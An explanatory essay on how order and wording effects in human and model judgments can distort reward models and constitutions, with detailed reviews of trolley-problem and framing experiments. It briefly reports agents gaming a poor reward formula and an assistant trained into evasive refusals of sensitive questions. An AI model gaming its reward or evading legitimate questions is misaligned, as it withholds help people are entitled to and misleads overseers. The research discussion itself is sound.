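# Order and Framing Effects in Human Feedback and Model Judgments for Value Learning

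## How judgments of cases become a value rule

Value learning tries to work out how an AI system should behave from judgments that people, or other models, give on particular cases. A developer shows a judge two answers to the same request and asks which is better, or describes a situation and asks how wrong an act in it would be. The developer then summarizes thousands of such judgments in a value rule, which guides the system on cases nobody has judged. The two main forms of value rule are a reward model, which learns from comparisons to give any response a score, and a constitution, which is a written list of principles for judging or training a model.

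Developers collect human judgments because writing the target down directly tends to go badly. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) ask what formula could score everything a household robot ought to do, and point out that agents trained on a poor formula often find ways to score highly without doing the job. Asking for judgments avoids the need for a formula, but what the system learns then depends on those judgments. Psychologists have known for decades that people's judgments can change with the order or wording of the questions, even when nothing relevant has changed.

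### From comparisons to a reward model or a constitution

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that later work treats as standard. OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, so each ranking contained between six and 36 pairs. This stage used about 33,000 prompts. A separate model, called the reward model, learned to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred by giving every answer a single number. Finally, the researchers trained the language model by trial and error to produce answers with high numbers, using the reward model in place of human judgments.

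Any two of these contractors agreed about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Many of the comparisons were therefore probably close calls, in which order or wording is most likely to decide the label. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that the result reflects the preferences of their labelers and researchers rather than "human values" in general.

Developers ask workers for judgments in different ways. Lambert's *Lecture 8* distinguishes ratings, which score one response alone, from rankings, which compare responses. Anthropic's early comparisons used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so workers had to favor one response, while other interfaces allow ties. Most developers then reduce these judgments to a winner and a loser.

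A model can also do the judging. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method developed at Anthropic in which a language model reads a conversation, two responses marked (A) and (B), and one principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The probabilities it gives to the two letters become the label. Anthropic collected about 183,000 comparisons on harmlessness this way, mixed them with 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both sets.

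There the judgments follow from the constitution, whereas principle extraction starts with judgments of cases and derives a list of principles from them. Inverse Constitutional AI, a research method, has a language model write principles that account for a set of comparisons. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts and gave their reasons. OpenAI had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, the company's written account of how its models should behave, and looked for where the two rankings differed. In one procedure, a reasoning model proposed changes to the text and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. In another, a researcher read the judgments and drafted changes, and a model checked them against the participants' reasons. OpenAI did not take the final proposals back to the participants,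 and it concedes that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback. The text matters in practice, since OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

A and B are two responses to the same prompt, and r(A) and r(B) are their scores, each a single number. The left side is the probability that a judge picks A over B. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any score difference t into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give A a 50% chance of being picked, a lead of 1 gives it about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability.

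The scores are not observed, so the developer starts from the recorded winners and losers and adjusts r until the formula makes those records as probable as possible. This means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)). A result the model had given a 90% probability adds about 0.1 to the sum being averaged, and one it had given 10% adds 2.3, so surprising labels affect the scores most.

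The formula allows for random variation in a judge's choices, but it also relies on several assumptions listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026): preferences form no cycles, one number captures them, only the difference in scores matters, and each comparison is independent of the others. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that human preferences do form cycles when different attributes dominate different comparisons, and that annotators differ from one another. A less visible assumption matters more for order and wording. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the model over an unordered pair, so the model has no term for which response appeared on the left, which pair came before, or how the question was worded. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) explicitly states that the pipeline treats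 preferences as independent of how the question is asked, which is why a single annotation per pair seems enough.

Suppose two responses, A and B, are equally good, but judges pick whichever is on the left 60% of the time. If A is always on the left, its fitted score is higher than B's by log(0.6/0.4), about 0.4. If A is on the left half the time, the gap disappears. The damage therefore depends on whether the irrelevant feature is correlated with particular responses. The model can fit the data well even when the scores are biased. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyses theoretically how consistent habits, such as favouring familiar formats or concise answers, can match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and so become part of the fitted reward as if they were value. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when no set of scores can match the data, training settles on the closest Bradley–Terry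 approximation, with the most weight on the pairs that occur most often.

### Order effects and framing effects

The term "order effect" covers three different things. A case-order effect is a change in the judgment of one case caused by the cases that came before it. For example, someone who has just condemned pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five others may then judge diverting the trolley onto one person more harshly. A question-order effect is a change in the answer to one question caused by an earlier question. An annotator who has just answered whether a response is harmful, for instance, may then rate it as less helpful. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of where it appears within a single question. Wu describes an experiment in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers preferred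 the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason.

The case-order effect is the one that directly breaks the independence assumption, since the seventh answer depends on the sixth. Ouyang and colleagues found that comparisons from the same ranking task were highly correlated, and they processed them together to stop the reward model from overfitting. This fixes the overfitting, but it would not remove a bias that shifted every answer in the task in the same direction.

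A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts or options in different words. The standard example is the "Asian disease" problem from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under program C, while program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, but described in terms of deaths instead of lives saved.

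| Wording | Certain program | Gamble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People "saved" | 72% | 28% |
| People who "die" | 22% | 78% |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people tend to avoid risk when they think about gains and seek it when they think about losses, and that the wording determines which they think about. Each student saw only one version, so the figures show a difference between groups, not individuals contradicting themselves. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

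The between-group shift is worrying for a developer who pools answers, because the two wordings produce clear but opposite majorities. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the certain program scores about 0.9 higher than the gamble under the first wording and about 1.3 lower under the second. If half the respondents saw each wording, about 47% of the pooled answers would favor the certain program, which looks like indifference even though neither group was indifferent.

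### A misread preference, or one made on the spot

That 47% can be interpreted in two ways. A respondent whose answer shifted may have a settled preference that the question measured badly, or may have had no settled preference and put one together while answering, out of whatever the question brought to mind. Slovic's 1995 review, *The Construction of Preference*, illustrates the difference with an old story about baseball umpires, one of whom calls pitches as he sees them while another insists that "they ain't nothing till I call them." The review favours the view that respondents construct their preferences as they answer.

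Slovic's main evidence is a violation of procedure invariance, the requirement that equivalent ways of asking yield the same ranking. He and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets. The first gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The second gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. The gamblers split about evenly when asked to choose between the bets. But 87% of those who had chosen the first, safer bet set a higher price on the second when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each. Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amounts of money when setting a price and on the chances of winning when choosing.

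The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit this finding, but the reversals persisted even with controls for 13 possible artifacts. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result could mean either that practice removed an error or that it created a stable preference where there had been none.

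Wu's own experiment, which used the kind of task that provides training data for reward models, has a similar ambiguity. Fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice. On 200 trials, the page secretly swapped in the response they had rejected, and they noticed only 9% of the time. People evidently are not strongly committed to such choices, but forgetting may account for much of this result, because the page showed one unfamiliar text without the other for comparison. Failing to notice the swap also does not make the original choice unreliable.

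The remedy depends on whether people have a settled preference before they are asked. If they do, a developer should look for the question that distorts it least, or average the answers to several questions. If they don't, no neutral question can reveal one, and the way the developer asks partly determines the answer. Slovic quotes a proposal that survey designers should in that case work as architects, helping people build a preference, rather than as archaeologists uncovering one.

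A constructed preference can still be worth learning. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether feedback data contain genuine preferences, argue that an annotator who picks A over B in 75% of contexts has shown a weak preference that a model can reasonably learn. They distinguish this from variation that depends on surface wording or presentation order, which a model should not learn, and from answers with no preference behind them. They expect stable preferences where one response is plainly better, and problems mostly on questions of value. One annotator in their data scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a reworded but nearly identical request at 0. They interpret this as a constructed preference, but a moment's inattention would explain a single pair of scores just as well.

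### Three claims

It is easy to slide from "people's answers move" to "the system learns the wrong values". Three separate claims lie along that path:

- Judgments shift: the verdict on a case changes with the order of the cases or the wording of the question.
- Stated principles shift: the general principles that people endorse or write down change as well.
- Learned rules shift: the reward model or constitution that a system ends up with comes out different.

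None of these claims follows from the one before. A respondent can judge a case more harshly because of what came before it and still hold the same principle. Opposite shifts in judgment can cancel out when a developer pools the answers. To test the claim about learned rules separately, a researcher would need to collect judgments on the same cases under different orders or wordings, derive a rule from each set, and compare the rules.

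An episode at Anthropic suggests the whole path is possible, though it falls short of such a test. Bai and colleagues report that their earlier assistant kept giving evasive answers to sensitive questions, which they attribute to simply asking workers to choose the more harmless response. Refusing to engage is about as harmless as a response can be, so the reward model probably learned to reward evasion. They add that the cause may also have been asking workers to pick the more harmful response, instead of the more harmless one, at each step of the conversation. These are explanations after the fact, without a controlled comparison. When they later told workers to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones, they changed the criterion as well as the wording.

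## How the order of cases changes people's moral judgments and stated principles

Most research on case-order effects in moral judgment uses the trolley problem, a family of dilemmas in which someone can save several people by causing the death of one. Philosophers have argued over these cases since the 1960s because small changes in how the one person dies greatly change whether people approve. The dilemmas are very different from choosing between two chatbot answers, but they have let researchers test two of the three claims separately, by asking the same people to judge cases and then to say which principles they accept.

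### Switch, Push and Drop

The largest of these experiments, from Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), used three cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by shoving a hiker with a heavy backpack into its path. In Drop, someone can pull a lever that drops a person into its path. Push and Drop both use the victim's body to stop the boxcar, whereas the death in Switch is a side effect, since diverting the boxcar would save the five even if the sidetrack were empty. Under the Doctrine of Double Effect, Push and Drop are therefore worse than Switch, and the physical contact in Push does not distinguish it from Drop.

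The respondents were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other fields. Everyone judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order, on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

| Case | Mean badness when first | Mean badness when second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
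| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The average rating of Switch moved by a full point, from the good side of the scale to just past neutral. The shift for Push was about a third as large but still statistically significant, as was the shift for Drop. Ratings of each case moved toward those of the case that respondents had judged before it. About 700 people rated Push, which the literature often describes as immovable, and a smaller study would probably miss a shift of this size.

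Because order affects ratings of Push and Switch unequally, it also changes how often people rate them the same. Among people who judged Switch first, 24% gave the two cases the same rating, compared with 45% of those who judged Push first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop did. People who start with Push condemn it and then tend to condemn Switch as well, whereas those who start with Switch usually approve of it and still condemn Push. Order thus influences whether a respondent appears to draw a moral distinction between the two acts, which matters to anyone inferring a principle from the answers.

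Each respondent saw only one order, so we cannot tell which individuals the order influenced. The difference between 24% and 45% implies that order determined the answer for at least about a fifth of respondents, and it may have made no difference to the rest.

The experiment repeated an earlier one from *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), which compared philosophers with two other groups on three types of case. Besides trolley cases, it used cases of moral luck, such as a drunk driver who hits a tree or, by bad luck, a girl, and cases contrasting acts with omissions, such as snatching a drowning person's life vest or failing to offer one's own. When philosophers started with Push, 73% rated the two trolley cases equally, compared with 54% when they started with Switch. Among philosophers with a PhD and a specialization or competence in ethics, the figures were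 75% and 50% (Schwitzgebel, *The Instability of Philosophers' Judgments about Hypothetical Moral Scenarios*, 2011).

Whether these effects count as large depends on what the ratings are used for. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, note that the average rating of Switch moved by only half a point in the 2012 study, less than a tenth of the scale. They consider that unimpressive as a model of how societies change their moral beliefs, and they doubt that results from trolley dilemmas carry over to other areas of morality. But when ratings are used to determine the majority view, a half-point shift near the middle of the scale can still change the result.

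### Which cases move

*Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2011) reviews earlier experiments and notes that the influence between cases was mostly one-way. In a 1996 study by Petrinovich and O'Neill, support for diverting the trolley averaged 2.9 on a scale from −5 to +5 when that case came first, and 1.5 when it came after two cases in which someone kills a healthy person to save five dying ones. Ratings of those two cases hardly changed with the order. Lanteri and colleagues found in 2008 that 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged it first, and 78% when they judged it after the footbridge case, a version of Push. Slightly under half accepted pushing in either order.

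From this, Wiegmann and colleagues proposed that order affects judgments only of acts that people accept in isolation, and only when they reject the case immediately before. They tested this with five versions of a dilemma in which a railroad employee named Karl can save three workers from a runaway train by causing a stranger's death. The least acceptable version was Push and the most acceptable was Standard, which is the same as Switch. The other three fell between them, with each version differing as little as possible from its neighbors. A hundred students judged one version each to provide a baseline. Fifty other people then judged all five, half starting from Standard and half from Push. On a scale from 1 (not at all) to 6 (absolutely), they rated whether Karl should act.

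| Version | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Standard | Sequence starting with Push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Standard | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Standard gave roughly the same ratings as those who had judged each version alone, while people who started with Push tended to reject the later cases too. Those who said no to their first case were much more likely to keep their answer than those who said yes. Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 said no to it, and 17 of those 20 still said no when they reached Standard four cases later. Of the 25 who started with Standard, 17 said yes to it, but 11 of those 17 had changed to no by the time they reached Push.

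People who judged Trap alone were slightly against it, and those who judged it after Push rated it even lower. Wiegmann and colleagues therefore made a small revision to the explanation. They concluded that the later case need not be acceptable for this effect to occur, only less objectionable than the one before.

Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the effect was so strong because each step between cases was small, so people had no obvious point at which to change their judgment. In the earlier experiments, which mostly went straight from Push to Switch, average approval fell but did not turn into disapproval. This explanation remains a guess, because they did not vary the size of the steps and each group had only 25 people. If it is right, a batch of close variants of one case would be especially prone to carryover.

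Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, replicated the basic asymmetry with 162 people recruited online. Participants rated Switch 0.6 standard deviations less acceptable after Push, but ratings of Push did not change after Switch. However, one experiment in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* found no detectable order effect when participants judged the footbridge and trolley cases with an unrelated, non-moral item in between. That item may have interrupted the carryover, but the experiment had no comparison group without it, and order was only a preliminary check in a study about something else.

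The trolley pattern also appears in more realistic legal cases, though less neatly. In *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, Troop and Lagnado (2025) ran five studies with 1,023 participants, most of them members of the public. In one, 199 people acted as a judge deciding whether a hospital patient could lawfully end his life on the premises so that his organs could save two others. When the patient had multiple sclerosis and his case came first, 61 of 98 people granted the application. When the same case came after that of a patient with depression, only 39 of 101 did, which reversed the majority verdict. The depression case was unpopular in both positions.

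Another of their studies did not fit this pattern. Participants acted as jurors in a murder trial of shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a crewmate. In one version, the captain and the mate secretly agree to kill the apprentice and do so while he sleeps. In the other, the crew draw lots, and the captain loses and consents. Jurors rated how reasonable it was for the sailors to plead that circumstances had forced them. The average rating for the apprentice's killers was 51.5 out of 100 when that case came first and 36.2 when it followed the captain's. Ratings for the captain's case barely changed. Only the more objectionable case shifted much, and its ratings moved away from those of the case before it, presumably because murdering a sleeping apprentice looked worse next to a fair lottery. A developer therefore cannot assume that carryover always makes neighboring judgments more alike.

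### Why a first case affects the next

One explanation is that emotion causes the order effect. Brain-imaging studies by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues found that cases like Push were more likely than cases like Switch to activate regions associated with emotional processing. On this account, the aversion that Push arouses lingers and affects how people then judge Switch. Starting with Switch encourages people to weigh harms against benefits, but they stop doing so when Push shocks them. If this is right, the order effect should weaken when the cases arouse little emotion.

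In *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas*, Wiegmann and Waldmann (2014) offered another explanation. They proposed that a first case draws attention to one path from the act to an outcome, and that this affects judgment of the next case only if that case contains a matching path. Push has a single chain, in which the shove kills the hiker and the hiker's body stops the boxcar. Switch has two branches, one from the lever to the rescue and one from the lever to the death. Judging Push first draws attention to the path from the act to a death. Switch also contains such a path, so the death on the sidetrack then stands out more. Judging Switch first draws attention to a path that leads to the rescue without passing through a death. Push contains no such path, so nothing transfers.

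To separate the two accounts, Wiegmann and Waldmann used a case in which someone pushes five people off the track to safety, and the train goes on to kill someone further along. If revulsion at Push lingers, it should lower ratings of this case too. Causal paths should not transfer, because neither case has a fork that the other's path could map onto. They found no order effect. As Mihailov and colleagues say, one example cannot settle which account is right.

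Mihailov and colleagues then removed more of the emotion, first by replacing the shove with a remotely operated trapdoor. The gap between judgments of the two cases still depended on their order, but order did not significantly change judgments of either case alone. They interpret this as evidence against the emotional account. This evidence seems weak to me, since we would also expect a smaller effect in a less upsetting case if the emotional account were true.

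The 2015 study's Drop data are a better test because far more people took part. The order effect on equal ratings was about as large with a lever (a rise of 24 points in Drop) as with a shove (21 points in Push), so physical contact, at least, does not drive the effect.

Their other test replaced people with teacups. In one case, a toy train is about to smash five cups, and someone can divert it toward a single cup. In the other, a toy truck threatens the five cups, and someone can stop it by throwing a cup at it. The causal structure is the same as in Switch and Push, so the causal account implies the usual one-way effect, while the emotional account implies no order effect. Instead, when 311 people judged whether the person should act, diverting became less acceptable after throwing, and throwing became more acceptable after diverting. Strong emotion is evidently not necessary for an order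 effect, but the causal account does not explain why this one ran in both directions, which Mihailov and colleagues call a puzzle.

A third explanation is that people want to be consistent. The cases have the same death toll, so someone who has just condemned sacrificing one life to save five may feel obliged to condemn doing so in the next case. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, treats this motive as part of the cause. A desire for consistency alone should move judgments of both cases toward each other, so the explanation must also assume that people hold some judgments too firmly to give them up. The 2015 results fit that version reasonably well, since the ratings of all three cases moved toward the rating of the case before, and the rating of the most strongly condemned case moved least. The shipwreck result does not fit, because the second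 verdict moved away from the first. Rehren and Blunden add that the experiments usually cited as evidence of consistency reasoning never measured it, and that rival explanations account for the same results.

The remaining possibility is that people learn something. Push might alert a respondent to an overlooked consideration that also applies to Switch, such as the one person's claim not to be killed. Troop and Lagnado note that this kind of explanation allows judgments of one case to change while judgments of the other stay the same, and allows change in either direction, which matches their results better than consistency does. However, when they tried to make the relevant information prominent by other means, the effect did not appear.

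If people judge a case differently because they learned from earlier ones, the later judgment may be the better one. The philosophers Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood raised this objection to the whole literature. They use "genuine ordering effects" only for differences measured after respondents have seen every case, because a rating taken midway may reflect a reasonable change of mind. Schwitzgebel (2015) concedes that most studies of novices cannot rule this out, but doubts that professional philosophers learned anything from two short trolley cases that would justify a change.

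### Expertise, familiarity and reflection

When early experiments showed that irrelevant factors influenced the public's intuitions, some philosophers replied that trained philosophers would do better. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* calls this reply the expertise defense. Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their 2015 study to test that defense under the conditions most favorable to it. The study also tests some obvious remedies available to anyone collecting human feedback, such as hiring experts or asking people to slow down.

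Half of the respondents received instructions to consider arguments on both sides, variants of each case and other ways of describing it, and then had to wait 15 seconds before answering. This roughly doubled median response times, to 98 seconds on the first trolley case and 66 on the second. These respondents were also less likely to rate the two cases equally (39% did, against 54% of the others). But the order of the cases affected their judgments just as much.

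Philosophers were about as susceptible to order effects as other academics. The study had a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference in how far order moved the two groups' ratings, so finding none is some evidence that the groups are similar. Order may have had less effect on how often philosophers rated cases equally, but this difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

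Familiarity with the issues did not reduce the order effect either. Among the philosophers, 77% already knew both the trolley problem and the Doctrine of Double Effect, 40% said they had held a stable opinion on them before the study, and 20% claimed expertise on them. The effect was no smaller in any of these groups and, if anything, tended to be larger. Among ethics specialists, equal ratings rose from 26% with Switch first to 56% with Push or Drop first, while among the remaining philosophers they rose from 42% to 52%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman advise caution about this apparent difference because the comparison included only 99 specialists and was one of many they made. With these smaller groups, the study could also have missed a modest benefit of specialist knowledge.

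Regina Rini, a philosopher who criticized the 2012 study, finds it strange that experts showed any effect. Experts who recalled their earlier verdicts would give the same ones in any order. Peter Singer, for example, has written for more than forty years about whether it is consistent to save a drowning child but give nothing to relieve global poverty, and Rini says he would not work out a new answer if asked. Rini's preferred explanation is that some philosophers never formed a view on trolley cases, or know that their reactions vary, and that this does no harm so long as they do not build theories on those reactions. The question about stable opinions was partly a response to this argument, but the people who claimed stability shifted their answers as much as the rest. Rini replies that few professionals like to describe their own opinions as unstable, so the question may not have identified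 the people whose opinions were stable.

The same respondents then answered two questions modeled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. One concerned a disease that would kill 800 people and the other a nuclear meltdown that would kill 600. Each respondent saw one question worded in terms of people "saved" and the other in terms of people who would "die". On the first question they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under the "die" wording and 32% under the "saved" wording. Among other academics, the figures were 83% and 43%. Neither the instruction to consider other descriptions nor prior knowledge of framing effects, which 62% of the philosophers reported, made a detectable difference.

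Order also affected answers here. On the second question, answers moved toward those people typically gave under the opposite wording, which respondents had just seen. A framing effect can therefore carry over to a later question that uses different words. The psychologist David Mandel argues that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", in which case choosing differently under the two wordings could be rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that such a reading should work the same way whether the question comes first or second, and that experts would know the numbers were meant to be exact. They leave open the possibility of some other rational explanation.

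Schwitzgebel and Cushman say they were surprised. They still expect that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would give the same answers in either order, but they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise at which the order effect disappears.

### From cases to principles

At the end of the 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to save several others is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing a death as a side effect of saving them. Answering "worse" counts as endorsing the Doctrine of Double Effect. Of the philosophers who had judged Switch first, 62% endorsed it, compared with 46% of those who had judged Push first.

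This result is harder to explain as learning than a shift between two cases is, because by then everyone had read the same cases. It meets Horne and Livengood's stricter definition of an order effect. Schwitzgebel suggests that the order first influenced whether philosophers rated Push and Switch differently, and that some of them then chose a principle to match their ratings. Someone who has just rated Push worse than Switch has a reason to endorse a doctrine that explains the difference.

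The gap was wider when Schwitzgebel and Cushman also took account of the order of the moral luck cases. When both pairs came in the order that encourages people to draw distinctions, 70% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine, compared with 28% when both came in the opposite order. Among PhDs specializing or competent in ethics, the figures were 62% and 29%. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had not predicted that the moral luck cases would influence endorsement of this doctrine, as a drunk driver's luck has nothing to do with the difference between means and side effects. The order may have made people generally more or less inclined to draw distinctions, or the result may be partly due to chance.

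Even in 2012, the results for the other principles were mixed. Philosophers' endorsement of a principle about moral luck shifted as predicted, but their endorsement of one about acts and omissions did not. Non-philosophers showed the opposite pattern.

Jeremy Pierce, a reader of Schwitzgebel's account, objected that finding a principle to fit one's judgments of cases is a respectable method in ethics. Principle extraction does essentially the same thing. Schwitzgebel answers that a principle chosen this way might even be true, but the judgments it fits depend partly on the order of the cases, which the philosophers themselves would not accept as a reason.

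The 2015 study repeated the test, and the effect on philosophers did not replicate.

| Respondents | Endorsed the doctrine, Switch first | Endorsed the doctrine, Push or Drop first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Philosophers, 2012 (Push only) | 62% | 46% |
| Philosophers, 2015 | 59% | 62% |
| Other academics, 2015 | 51% | 58% |

The other academics moved in the opposite direction to the prediction, and the effect was barely statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman have no explanation for this, but report finding the same reversal among non-philosophers in 2012. Schwitzgebel wrote that year that those answers were unrelated to the order, so the earlier reversal was presumably slight.

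The more similar the two studies were, the more the failure counts against the 2012 result. For all philosophers in 2015, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 12 points in the unexpected direction to 6 points in the expected one, which excludes the original difference of 16 points. But the conditions had changed. Half of the respondents were told to reflect, half saw Drop instead of Push, the questions about risk came between the trolley cases and the principle, and the cases on moral luck and omissions were gone. A third of the philosophers also knew of earlier research on how philosophers respond to trolley problems. Only 66 philosophers didn't know of such research, saw Push and weren't told to reflect. Among them the figures were 55% and 54%, with an interval from −26 to +23 points, which is too wide to confirm or rule out the original effect.

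The original estimate was also imprecise. By a rough calculation, its p-value of .02 implies a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true difference in 2012 could have been as small as 3 points. An effect of 3 to 6 points would be compatible with both studies. In 2015, under the same changed conditions, the order of the cases clearly affected judgments of Switch, but the further effect on endorsement of the principle did not replicate. Nobody appears to have published another replication of that further effect since.

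In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether harming one person to help several is better, worse or the same when done in a personal, face-to-face way rather than less personally. Philosophers' answers depended on which cases they had seen. Of those who had seen Drop, 32% said better and 10% said worse, compared with 22% and 16% of those who had seen Push. The order of the cases made no detectable difference to these answers. Other academics showed no clear effect of either the cases they saw or their order.

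The choice of cases did affect the other academics' views on the Doctrine of Double Effect, which 60% endorsed after seeing Push and 50% after seeing Drop. The doctrine treats those two cases alike, so the difference between them gives no reason to accept or reject it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that the physical shove widens the gap between people's judgments of Push and Switch, and that people then use the doctrine to explain the gap even though it did not cause it. Philosophers showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

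These results call for some caution, because each appeared in only one of the two groups and the study tested many relationships. They also concern the choice of cases rather than their order. Someone who has just imagined shoving a hiker to death has a vivid example of personal harm in mind, and might reasonably give it some weight. Still, a developer who asks people for their principles after a set of cases should expect the choice of cases to affect the answers, perhaps more than their order does.

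Troop and Lagnado's shipwreck study found a correlation consistent with this. When asked about the law in general, 88% of jurors said that each case should be decided on its own merits, and the rest said that similar cases should be treated the same. Of the jurors who had given the same verdict twice, 16% chose the second principle, compared with 5% of the other jurors. Giving the same verdict twice may have led some jurors to choose that principle, or they may have already held it when they gave their verdicts.

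Order can also affect how people apply a principle whose wording is fixed. Mihailov and colleagues asked some participants whether the person in each trolley case had broken the rule not to kill. Those who had already judged Push were somewhat more likely to say that diverting the trolley broke the rule, though this result was borderline statistically significant. Answers about Push did not depend on the order. There was no such effect when the cases involved teacups and a household rule against breaking them. If the result for the rule against killing holds up, annotators who work from the same written rule could still label the same case differently depending on which case they judged just before it.

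## How wording and answer format change people's moral judgments

Wording can change a person's moral judgment even when they judge only one case and have no earlier answer to influence them. Answer format matters too, because people who rate two acts separately may rank them differently from people who see both at once. Psychologists have studied wording much more than answer format, but most of their evidence on wording comes from variations on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem.

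### How large wording effects are

In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described the same options either by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, or by their bad ones, such as lives lost. The researchers converted the results to Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two groups' average answers by the typical spread of answers. Among experiments that showed each person one wording, the pooled d was 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57), a medium-sized effect by convention.

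The table translates this into percentages. The last two rows are approximate conversions, which assume that opinion would otherwise be evenly divided.

| Estimate | Cohen's d | Choose the option when the wording favors it | Choose it under the other wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tversky and Kahneman's original result | about 1.3 | 72% | 22% |
| Pooled experiments | 0.50 | 60% | 40% |
| Pooled experiments, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 | 54% | 46% |

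Small studies in the collection tended to report larger effects than big ones, and suspiciously many results were right at the threshold of statistical significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results, or that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results crossed the threshold. They estimated that including 93 missing results would reduce the average effect to 0.22, a large drop. This method assumes that missing results fully explain why small studies reported larger effects. If small studies also used stronger wordings, the method would correct too much, so I would treat 0.22 as a rough figure.

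Effects also varied a lot between experiments. Before any correction for bias, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 1.1. Little of this variation came from the kind of participant or setting. Effects were about as large online as in the laboratory, and there was no statistically significant difference between students and other people, or between scenarios with and without lives at stake. The original disease problem produced somewhat larger effects (0.55) than the other scenarios (0.46).

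About 85% of the results came from the disease problem or a modified version of it, such as one with a different catastrophe or number of lives. The pooled figure therefore mostly reflects one kind of gamble, and fewer than 40 results concern anything else.

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested a wider range of framings in the experiment they describe on Daily Nous. In one scenario, a man on a pier can make a loud noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants rated how much they agreed that he should make the noise, "which will result in" either the swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed, depending on the version. This small change in wording significantly affected laypeople's answers. Of the five framings, their version of the disease problem had the largest effect. A framing based on the supposed difference between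 judging one's own acts and judging other people's probably had no effect, which would fit another failed replication.

In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, participants judged 15 short cases using one of four adjectives, and were more willing to call an act "wrong" or "inappropriate" than "forbidden" or "blameworthy". The words differ in meaning (someone can think an act is wrong without blaming the person who did it), so this isn't strictly a framing effect. But a developer who used them interchangeably in instructions to annotators would probably get different labels depending on the word.

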